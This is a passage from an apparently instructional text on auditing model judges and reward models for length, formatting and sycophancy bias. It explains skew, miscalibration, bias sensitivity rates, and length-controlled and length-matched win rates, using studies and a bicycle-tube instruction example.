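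Finally, at least some judges should change a tube before they vote. The plan-following users could tell little from reading alone about which plan would help them, and a novice who has just trapped a tube will probably understand why D includes checkpoints. The evidence that doing the task improves verdicts is mixed, though, because people's opinions of a model can follow their expectations even after they have worked with it. Since a judge is a beginner only for the first repair, the evaluator should have different judges use different versions for it, again with a thorn in each tyre, and then show each judge both versions.

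A panel of 20 is far too small to measure success rates, but it allows a useful comparison if half the judges do the repair before voting and the other half only read the instructions. A large difference between the two groups' votes would be a reason to distrust verdicts based on reading alone for this kind of task. Agreement would be at most mild reassurance, because a comparison with 10 people per group could easily miss a real difference.

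## Testing a model judge for length and style bias

A model judge can compare thousands of answers in less time than it takes to recruit a panel of 20 people, but if it favours long answers, that bias can affect all of its comparisons. It is easier to test than a person because earlier comparisons don't affect it if each one is a fresh request. The evaluator can therefore show it the same pair repeatedly and change one thing at a time.

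The test uses counterfactual pairs like those among the tube instructions, but it covers a hundred or more requests and changes the same feature in every pair. The steps below mostly follow Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested four reward models and three model judges this way.

### Building the pairs

The evaluator collects requests like those the judge will handle, with one answer to each, and has a language model rewrite each answer to add more of the feature being tested. To test for length bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

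The evaluator has the rewriting model shorten the longer version, then compares these two versions rather than comparing the longer one with the original. Rewriting also smooths awkward phrases, corrects slips and gives the text the model's usual tone, and any of these changes could lead the judge to prefer a rewritten version over the original. The two rewritten versions both have these side effects.

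Someone should then check the pairs, because models don't always follow such instructions. In *Judging the Judges*, 16 of 50 supposed expansions came out shorter than the originals, so the evaluator should go by the actual word counts. Added content is harder to notice. One of Bharadwaj's sample answers lists three benefits of exercise, and its longer version adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. A reader could reasonably want that advice, so a judge's preference for the longer version wouldn't prove a length bias.

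The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because many judges are sensitive to order. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 model judges in seven languages and found that on average only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after a swap. A simple way to combine the two results is to count a win for the longer version as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then take the average. Reward models don't need the swap because they score each answer separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report swapping the order for their three model judges, so position may have affected those results.

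Finally, people judge the same pairs, because a model judge that picks the longer version 60% of the time may be matching human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human choices per pair and used the majority.

### Skew and miscalibration

Two numbers summarise the results. Skew is how often the judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. For $N$ pairs,

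$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(\Delta s_i > 0), \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| I(\Delta s_i > 0) - H_i \right| .$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the judge's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. The indicator $I$ is 1 if that difference is positive and 0 otherwise. $H_i$ is 1 if most people chose the version with more of the feature and 0 if they chose the other. If a judge picks a winner without giving scores, $I$ is 1 when it picks the version with more of the feature.

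Suppose two judges, J and K, and a group of people each compare ten pairs of long and short answers.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | long | long | long | short | short | short | short | short | short | short |
| Judge J | long | long | short | long | long | long | long | short | short | short |
| Judge K | short | short | short | short | short | short | short | long | long | long |

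J has a skew of 60%, compared with 30% for people. Its choices differ from theirs on pairs 3 to 7, so its miscalibration is 50%. K is a worse judge than J. Its choices differ from people's on six pairs, a miscalibration of 60%, even though its skew is the same as theirs, 30%, which suggests no length bias.

The evaluator therefore has to compare skew with the human figure, and skew can't show whether the judge picks the right long answers. Miscalibration covers every kind of disagreement, including those that have nothing to do with length, so the evaluator needs both measures.

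### Expansion pairs and truncation pairs

In an expansion pair, one version is longer but has no extra content. A judge that penalises only padding and a judge that penalises all long answers would both choose the shorter version, so expansion pairs alone can't distinguish them. The evaluator also needs truncation pairs, in which the shorter version has lost something useful.

| A judge that | Expansion pair | Truncation pair |
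|---|---|---|
| rewards length | chooses the longer version | chooses the longer version |
| rewards content | chooses the shorter version or a tie | chooses the longer version |
| penalises length | chooses the shorter version | chooses the shorter version |

*Judging the Judges* used 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs. In the expansion pairs, the base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. For the truncation pairs, a program cut answers from about 485 words to 182. The expansion score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a positive score means the judge preferred longer answers.

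| Judge | Expansion score | Chose the complete answer in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

One sentence in the paper describes all five expansion scores as negative, which contradicts the paper's abstract, detailed results and definition of the score. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

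The first three judges favoured longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to rewarding content alone. With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance. The truncation results are less reassuring than they look, because an answer that has lost 60% of its text is obviously incomplete. An evaluator of instructions should instead remove a single necessary step, since Version C still looks finished without the tyre check.

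### Five features and seven judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, using 100 pairs for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The requests used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Each sycophancy request expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness requests were about research on language technology.

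The four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their miscalibration was above 50% for both vagueness and jargon. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, which would have looked alarming without the human choices, but people liked it about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.

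Model judges and reward models differed on sycophancy. The model judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. The rewriting prompt asked for validation that was not "over the top", so these pairs test whether judges prefer mild agreement. They don't show how the judges would treat an answer that accepted a cyclist's false belief that the tyre was fine.

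Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement arises because the people disagreed with each other. The paper reports 71.9% agreement on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so all three people chose the same answer in only about 16% of those pairs, roughly what random choices would produce. Even an unbiased judge would often disagree with such a majority. The skew figures are more reliable because errors on individual pairs partly cancel when averaged. An evaluator can estimate this noise by having a second group of people judge the same pairs and calculating that group's miscalibration against the first.

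The human figures for vagueness have another weakness. The questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and they knew what the study was about.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one of the two answers was structured, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from such imbalances to treat lists and technical terms as signs of quality.

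The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices on their test pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They conclude that training can turn slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

This explanation is plausible, but structure had the larger imbalance and very little miscalibration, while jargon had a small imbalance and a lot of miscalibration. The study also didn't include a reward model trained on different data for comparison. The best evidence that the training data matter comes from experiments that change them.

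### When the longer answer is worse

Length bias is more serious if it makes a worse answer win, as when version C beats A. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to test for this. It covers 12 kinds of bias, including length, attractive formatting, sycophancy and confident wording.

Each test starts with two answers that people have already ranked. For length, a model shortens the better answer and lengthens the worse one. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of correct verdicts that this change turns into wrong ones:

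$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}} .$$

If a judge is right about 80 of 100 original pairs and gets 24 of those 80 wrong after the change, its BSR is 30%.

For length, the BSR was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13.0% for Kimi K2, 30.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 66.0% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to BSR. Two reward models judged 84.5% and 84.2% of the original length pairs correctly, but their BSRs were 38.2% and 15.5%.

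Some flips are ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its verdicts were only slightly worse overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of bias. Another weakness is that no person compared the rewritten length pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the better answer was still better, but it may have missed cases where shortening removed something important.

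### Judges that reason first

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes judges more robust, but they compared different models, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, did much worse on length than Kimi K2, which was not designed to reason at length.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same small model, Qwen3 4B. They lengthened the worse of two answers and measured how consistent the verdicts were. Consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without it. Reasoning took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation.

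*Judging the Judges* found the opposite when the longer answer was just padded. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised GPT-4o's expansion score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. Perhaps reasoning helps a judge find a fault in a long answer, but leads it to find more to praise when there is no fault. If so, a reasoning judge would be better at rejecting C but no better at choosing A over B. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies used different models and prompts.

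### Length in ordinary answers

Length bias looks milder when the answers have not been rewritten for a test. Mikhailov and colleagues had people and model judges compare 2,205 pairs of answers by different models. The model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, averaged over seven languages and five criteria, including truthfulness, naturalness and overall quality.

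In these pairs, the longer answer often contained more content. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time here but only 33.7% of the time in Bharadwaj's test, where the extra text was mostly padding. The automated judges chose it 64.9% and 60.1% of the time, respectively. People therefore seem to have distinguished added content from padding much more than the judges did, but this comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different judges and requests.

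The gap between judges and people also varies widely by judge, length difference and language. GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did, while Phi-4-mini chose it 2.0 points less often. For overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 points when the answers were within 25% of each other in length. When the longer answer was at least twice as long, judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than people did. The gap for overall quality was 8.9 points in Norwegian and Spanish, but in Hindi people favoured longer answers slightly more than judges did.

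Ties were a particular problem. When the human labeller called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of these ties could be mistakes.

Voting among several judges doesn't solve the problem. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of them was also wrong 69% of the time, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge.

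### More words or more time

The different meanings of "longer" are easier to separate in speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested judges that compare the quality of recorded speech. They started with short sentences such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and fuller sentences with the same meaning. They also lengthened recordings of the short sentences by adding silence or repeating the speech.

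| Comparison | Average preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Short sentence plus silence, against the short sentence | 0.41 |
| Short sentence repeated, against the short sentence | 0.46 |
| Fuller sentence, against the short sentence | 0.71 |
| Fuller sentence, against the short sentence plus silence of equal length | 0.70 |

When the judges compared recordings in pairs, they favored fuller wording but not extra time alone. People preferred the fuller sentence 54.7% of the time, which could be chance, but they judged only 18 such pairs. When the judges scored each recording separately, the fuller sentences had no consistent advantage. Separate scores may therefore be worth trying for written answers too, though a coarse scale can hide a bias because both answers may get the same score.

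Speech judges may not behave like judges of text, but the design is still useful because written answers can also be padded with repetition or with new words that add little. An audit that tested only repetition might miss a judge's bias toward the second kind of padding, such as version B's paragraphs on multi-tools.

### Retraining a biased judge

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with additional training examples. They took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

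Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, though those increases could be due to chance.

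For length, skew fell by 15.2 points, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The models chose longer answers less often, but it isn't clear that they got better at choosing the right answers.

Zhou and colleagues made harder examples by having GPT-4o write plausible answers that contained subtle errors and one of the biased features. Training on these examples reduced the BSR of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without them reduced it to 20.7%.

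After this training, the judge was right about 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. Making the worse answer longer, prettier or more confident made it easier for the judge to reject. The judge may have learned to treat these features as signs of a bad answer, which is a bias in the opposite direction. JudgeBiasBench's length test can't reveal this bias, because the lengthened answer is always the worse one.

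Such a judge could penalise D for its checkpoints. To prevent this, developers could add training examples in which the longer answer wins because it contains something the reader needs. They could then use truncation pairs to check whether the added examples had worked.

### Changing the prompt or the layout

Most evaluators can't retrain their judge. *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of using a judge without retraining it, including a plain prompt, a rubric, step-by-step analysis, reversing the order of the answers, and votes by several models. The best method combined a rubric, step-by-step analysis, and judging each pair in both orders. On 400 pairs, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

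The same method increased four of the five judges' preference for expanded answers. Claude's expansion score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while becoming more biased toward longer answers. The preference may have increased because the rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which longer answers may appear to have. No method reduced length bias in all five judges.

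Reversing the order also lowered accuracy on pairs where one answer was clearly better, because the method declared a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On a test made up of such pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

Layout had a larger effect than length. The judges compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. The readers agreed on only about half the pairs, so 57% is a rough estimate.

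Evaluators can reduce this bias by giving both answers the same layout before the model judges them. For instructions, both answers should have numbered steps, so that people can find their place, and no bold type or decorative headings. If evaluators also want to compare the layouts, they will need to have people use the instructions.

### What one audit can justify

An audit covers only one version of a judge, with one prompt and one kind of request. Changing the prompt gave GPT-4o a preference for longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred formatting when judging answers to maths questions but had no preference for it in creative writing. A judge that passes an audit on short factual answers could therefore still fail on repair instructions. The evaluator should also repeat the audit whenever the developer updates the model.

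Reading the judge's explanations is no substitute for testing it. When Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations for verdicts that the annotators had rejected, 87% supported the judge's verdict and 2% supported the annotators'. Huo and colleagues found that speech judges rarely mentioned the change that had affected their choice. A judge may call B "more thorough" without indicating that it would say the same of C.

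For instructions, the human majority isn't always the right standard either, because people who only read plans were poor at telling which would help them. The evaluator can avoid this problem by building pairs whose correct verdict is already known:

| Pair, judged for a novice | Should win | A wrong verdict suggests that the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A, or A with sentences about valves | A | rewards padding or extras |
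| A, or A without the tyre check | A | misses a necessary step |
| A, or C | A | lets length and polish outweigh an omission |
| A, or D | D | penalises useful support |
| D, or A with enough about valves to match D's length | D | can't recognise useful support |

The last pair is especially informative because the judge can't decide it by length. The verdicts involving D depend on the evidence that checkpoints help novices, so they are less certain than the verdict against C.

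The evaluator needs similar pairs for many kinds of instructions. With 100 pairs of each type, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a strong bias but not a slight one. The evaluator should set an acceptable error rate for each type beforehand, since an overall average could hide the fact that a judge is right on every pair that tests padding but wrong on every pair that tests for a missing step.

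A judge that fails one part of the audit may still be useful. If it is reliable except when one answer is at least twice as long as the other, people can judge those pairs and the model can judge the rest. If it often misses an omitted step, a mechanic has to check every answer first, because adjusting for length later won't correct for a missing tyre check.

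## Correcting comparison results for length

When evaluators have to use a judge that favours long answers, or votes that people cast months ago, they can still adjust the results. HealthBench Professional deducts a fixed amount per character. Length control instead uses the comparisons to estimate what the result would be if the answers were equally long.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) made the method widely known. AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 requests. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each request, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them write more.

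### A model with three terms

Dubois and colleagues fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdict. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a request $x$,

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\, s + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big], \qquad s = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\text{SD}}\right).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number $z$, called the logit, into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

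The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in strength between the two models. The second term is the effect of length, where $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and SD is the standard deviation of their difference across requests. The tanh function keeps $s$ between −1 and 1, so another hundred words make less difference when one answer is already much longer than the other. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length sways the judge for this pair of models. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

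To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set $s$ to zero, calculate the probability for every request and average the results. The baseline still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a 60% win rate into 40%. Dividing the win rate by length would generally lose these properties.

Suppose the requests are equally difficult, so the third term drops out, and the fitted formula is

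$$\text{logit} = -0.1 + 1.0 \times s .$$

If the tested model's answers are longer, with $s = 0.5$, the logit is 0.4 and the model wins about 60% of the time. At $s = 0$ the logit is −0.1 and the win rate is about 47.5%. The raw result favours the tested model, and the controlled result slightly favours the baseline.

The two coefficients can be estimated because the difference in length varies between requests. Suppose the tested model's answer is longer on half the requests ($s = 0.5$) and wins about 60% of the time, and is shorter on the other half ($s = -0.5$) and wins about 35%. Only a strength of −0.1 and a length coefficient of 1.0 fit both figures. If the answer were longer by the same amount every time, the formula couldn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

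### Prompts for short and long answers

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change the scores by telling models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
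| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points but its length-controlled win rate by only about 10. Controlling for length almost eliminated the difference for Mixtral, but only reduced it from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1.

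Even a perfect correction might not make the three controlled figures equal, since a model told to be concise may leave out something the reader needs, and should then lose. GPT-4 Turbo's controlled rate fell by 8 points with the concise prompt and rose by less than 2 with the detailed one. Shortening may have removed useful content while lengthening mostly added padding, but an incomplete correction could also produce this pattern.

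Length control also changed the order of the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The main evidence that the controlled ranking is better comes from a comparison with Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

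Arena's voters may favour long answers too. Suppose they have a slight bias towards length and the model judge has a strong one. Removing some of the judge's bias would bring the two rankings closer together even if both still rewarded padding, but removing all of it might push them apart again. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge had been more biased than the voters, but it can't show that either ranking is free of length bias. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" for this reason.

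A correlation between model rankings is also weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct. Raw win rates on the leaderboard ranged from about 2% to 50%. Almost any sensible test would put models that far apart in roughly the right order, but choosing between A and D is much harder.

### Style control on Arena

Later in 2024, Arena's own team began adjusting its votes. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

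$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(u_i - u_j + \sum_f c_f\, z_f\Big).$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities of the two models, and $z_f$ is the difference between their answers on feature $f$. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The coefficient $c_f$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is associated with winning, and the leaderboard ranks models by $u$ alone.

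The correction divides the difference on each feature by the total for both answers, then standardises the result. Twenty extra tokens matter little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the ratio is 0.02, but a lot between answers of 20 and 40, where it is 0.33. Measured in words, the length ratio is $70/350 = 0.2$ for D against A and $280/560 = 0.5$ for B against A.

| Features in the formula | Length | List items | Headings | Bold |
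|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the formula, an answer one standard deviation longer has about 28% higher odds of winning ($e^{0.249} \approx 1.28$). Between two equally strong models, it would win about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the formula omits length, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. So we can't read each coefficient as the separate effect of one feature.

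The adjustment moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality might be correlated for reasons the formula doesn't account for, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. But tone is sometimes part of what the user asked for. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them.

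Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique as style control to correct for two other biases in a new kind of comparison, which begins partway through a user's chat with one model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

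The coefficients from one site can't safely be used on another. Huang and colleagues ran their own arena, in which people compared assistants that AI agents had trained. The coefficient for length was 0.169 in the first round and 0.394 in the second. The coefficient for list items was 0.294 in the first round, nearly ten times Arena's 2024 figure, and 0.222 in the second. These estimates are uncertain because they come from about 800 and 1,100 votes, but they are a good reason to fit the formula to the votes being adjusted.

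### Is the adjusted ranking more accurate?

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the French comparison site compar:IA. Adjusting for length, formatting and features of the language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

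Many people would find the adjusted order more believable only because it matches what they already thought, so the researchers compared the rankings with tests that involve no voting. The raw ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests, though each drop could be due to chance.

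These results don't support the common assumption that an adjusted ranking must be more accurate, but they also don't show that the raw ranking is better. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the models matched to the index, so the comparison can't show whether the most striking changes in rank were improvements. Tests of mathematics or coding also don't measure whether someone can follow an explanation.

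Zilinskas and colleagues also found that length mattered much more among short answers. Among answers shorter than the median, being one standard deviation longer went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. One explanation is that extra paragraphs are less likely to add something useful as an answer gets longer. A single coefficient for length would average the two effects and fit neither group well.

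### When the extra words are the improvement

The main objection to length control is that useful content takes up space, so some of the effect of quality on the verdict passes through length. Dubois and colleagues treat any effect of the choice of model that passes through length as bias to be removed. In their view, the judge should respond to the quality of the answer.

Version D shows the problem clearly. Suppose an evaluator writes an A-type and a D-type version of the instructions for a hundred different tasks. Some tasks need one checkpoint and others two. Expert judges who have watched novices do these tasks compare the versions, and they care only about the checkpoints. With one checkpoint, $s$ is 0.25 and the D-type version wins 57% of the time. With two, $s$ is 0.5 and it wins 65%. The formula that fits these results is

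$$\text{logit} = 0 + 1.2 \times s ,$$

and at $s = 0$ it gives 50%. The controlled result is that D is no better than A, even though the judges had no length bias at all.

A judge who ignored the checkpoints and just liked longer text could produce the same votes, so the lengths and verdicts can't show whether a judge preferred D for its checkpoints or its length. Controlling for length also makes little sense here, because D would have to lose its checkpoints or some of its steps to be as short as A.

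The objection is weaker for comparisons between whole models. If one model writes 400 words whether it is asked how to repair a tyre or what the capital of Australia is, much of the difference in length between its answers and another model's is probably habit. The adjustment will then remove more bias and less substance, although it will still remove some substance.

Length control can also raise the score of a model that leaves out needed content. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack in which they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost, but the formula attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled rate was 25.9%. The researchers then added a penalty on large length coefficients, so that the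 formula attributes losses to the model first. This reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Nobody is likely to submit instructions a few characters long. But if a model often saves words by dropping a step, as in the copy of A without the tyre check, the length correction could similarly cancel some of the model's deserved losses.

### Matching lengths instead

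In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) attribute an answer's success in a comparison to two things, desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length, and includes qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, a mathematical estimate of how much information the answer adds to the request.

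Their experiments with GPT-4 changed one part at a time. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the usual answers. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered it. The judge therefore seemed to reward information more than length itself. The win rate against the standard baseline also fell from 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words to 67.0% for answers of 800 to 1,000 words.

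When applied to instructions, this division can separate new information from repetition, but it can't show whether the reader needs the new information. For example, D's checkpoints and B's advice on multi-tools both raise information mass because both tell the reader something new.

Hu and colleagues' alternative to length control is AdapAlpaca, which matches the baseline to the tested answer's length before judging. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each request, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. A tested answer of 450 words is compared with the reference of 400 to 600 words, so evaluators don't have to estimate what the result would have been at equal length.

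The researchers also had 25 people from the technology industry compare answers. They criticise length control because its figures were far from these people's votes on the ordinary AlpacaEval pairs. When GPT-4 had to be concise, people preferred its answers 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. But length control isn't meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length. The fairer comparison is with people's votes on the matched pairs:

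| GPT-4's instructions | People, matched lengths | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 29.6% | 35.2% | 16.0% |
| Be detailed | 56.0% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 58.9% | 49.4% | 70.2% |

In all three rows, the length-controlled figure is closer to the matched votes than the raw figure is. But the length-controlled figure did badly with concise answers from two weaker models. People preferred Llama 3 70B's concise answers in 7.2% of matched pairs and Qwen1.5 72B's in 8.6%, while the length-controlled rates were 25.7% and 31.0%. Perhaps nearly all of these answers were shorter than the baseline's, so the formula had to predict results at equal length from data with almost no equal-length pairs.

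Matching can also show how much of an improvement comes from length. Preference training raised the win rate of Tülu 2 70B, an open model, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on the length-matched AdapAlpaca, while its average answer grew from 184 words to 267. Longer answers therefore don't seem to explain much of the gain.

The bands are too wide for the tube instructions. A has about 140 words and would be compared with references that average 146. D has about 210, which puts it in the next band, where the references average 355. D could easily get a lower win rate than A just because its references are longer. An evaluator with only a few versions should match the lengths exactly, as in the earlier comparison of D with a copy of A that has extra sentences about valves.

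Hu and colleagues acknowledge that even with exact matching, adding material to a good short answer or cutting material from a long one can alter the answer's quality. A person should therefore check the matched versions before the judges see them.

### Moving a controlled score

A developer can still change a length-controlled score by changing the length of the answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. The researchers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by tightening or loosening the limit. They regard this as a way to manipulate the score, but the change in score could be partly fair, since some limits may have produced better answers.

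Huang and colleagues' experiment is just as ambiguous. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received people's votes on the assistant it had trained and then trained it for up to three more days. The assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below an NVIDIA reference model to 35 below. An answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be much use, so a large part of this gain may be real. But the training could have changed many other things, and we can't rule out that the style control missed part of the effect of length.

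*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a length limit in the request. Its test adds a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval requests. Each limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. A response that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit.

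In that test, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit in 49.3% of its answers, and Llama 3 8B in 7.0%. GPT-4 Turbo still had the higher win rate, 29.2% compared with 22.5%. The win rate therefore mixes answer quality with the ability to count words, and the two should be reported separately. An answer one word over the limit also loses as completely as one 200 words over.

Setting the length limit by the shortest strong answer is also risky for instructions. If one of the three strong models had written version A, version D would lose automatically because its checkpoints would put it over the limit.

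### When to report raw, controlled and matched results

A raw win rate measures how often people or models chose one set of answers over another, as written. A controlled rate estimates how much of any lead remains after removing everything associated with length, useful or not. A matched comparison tests whether one answer's content is better when both answers have the same number of words.

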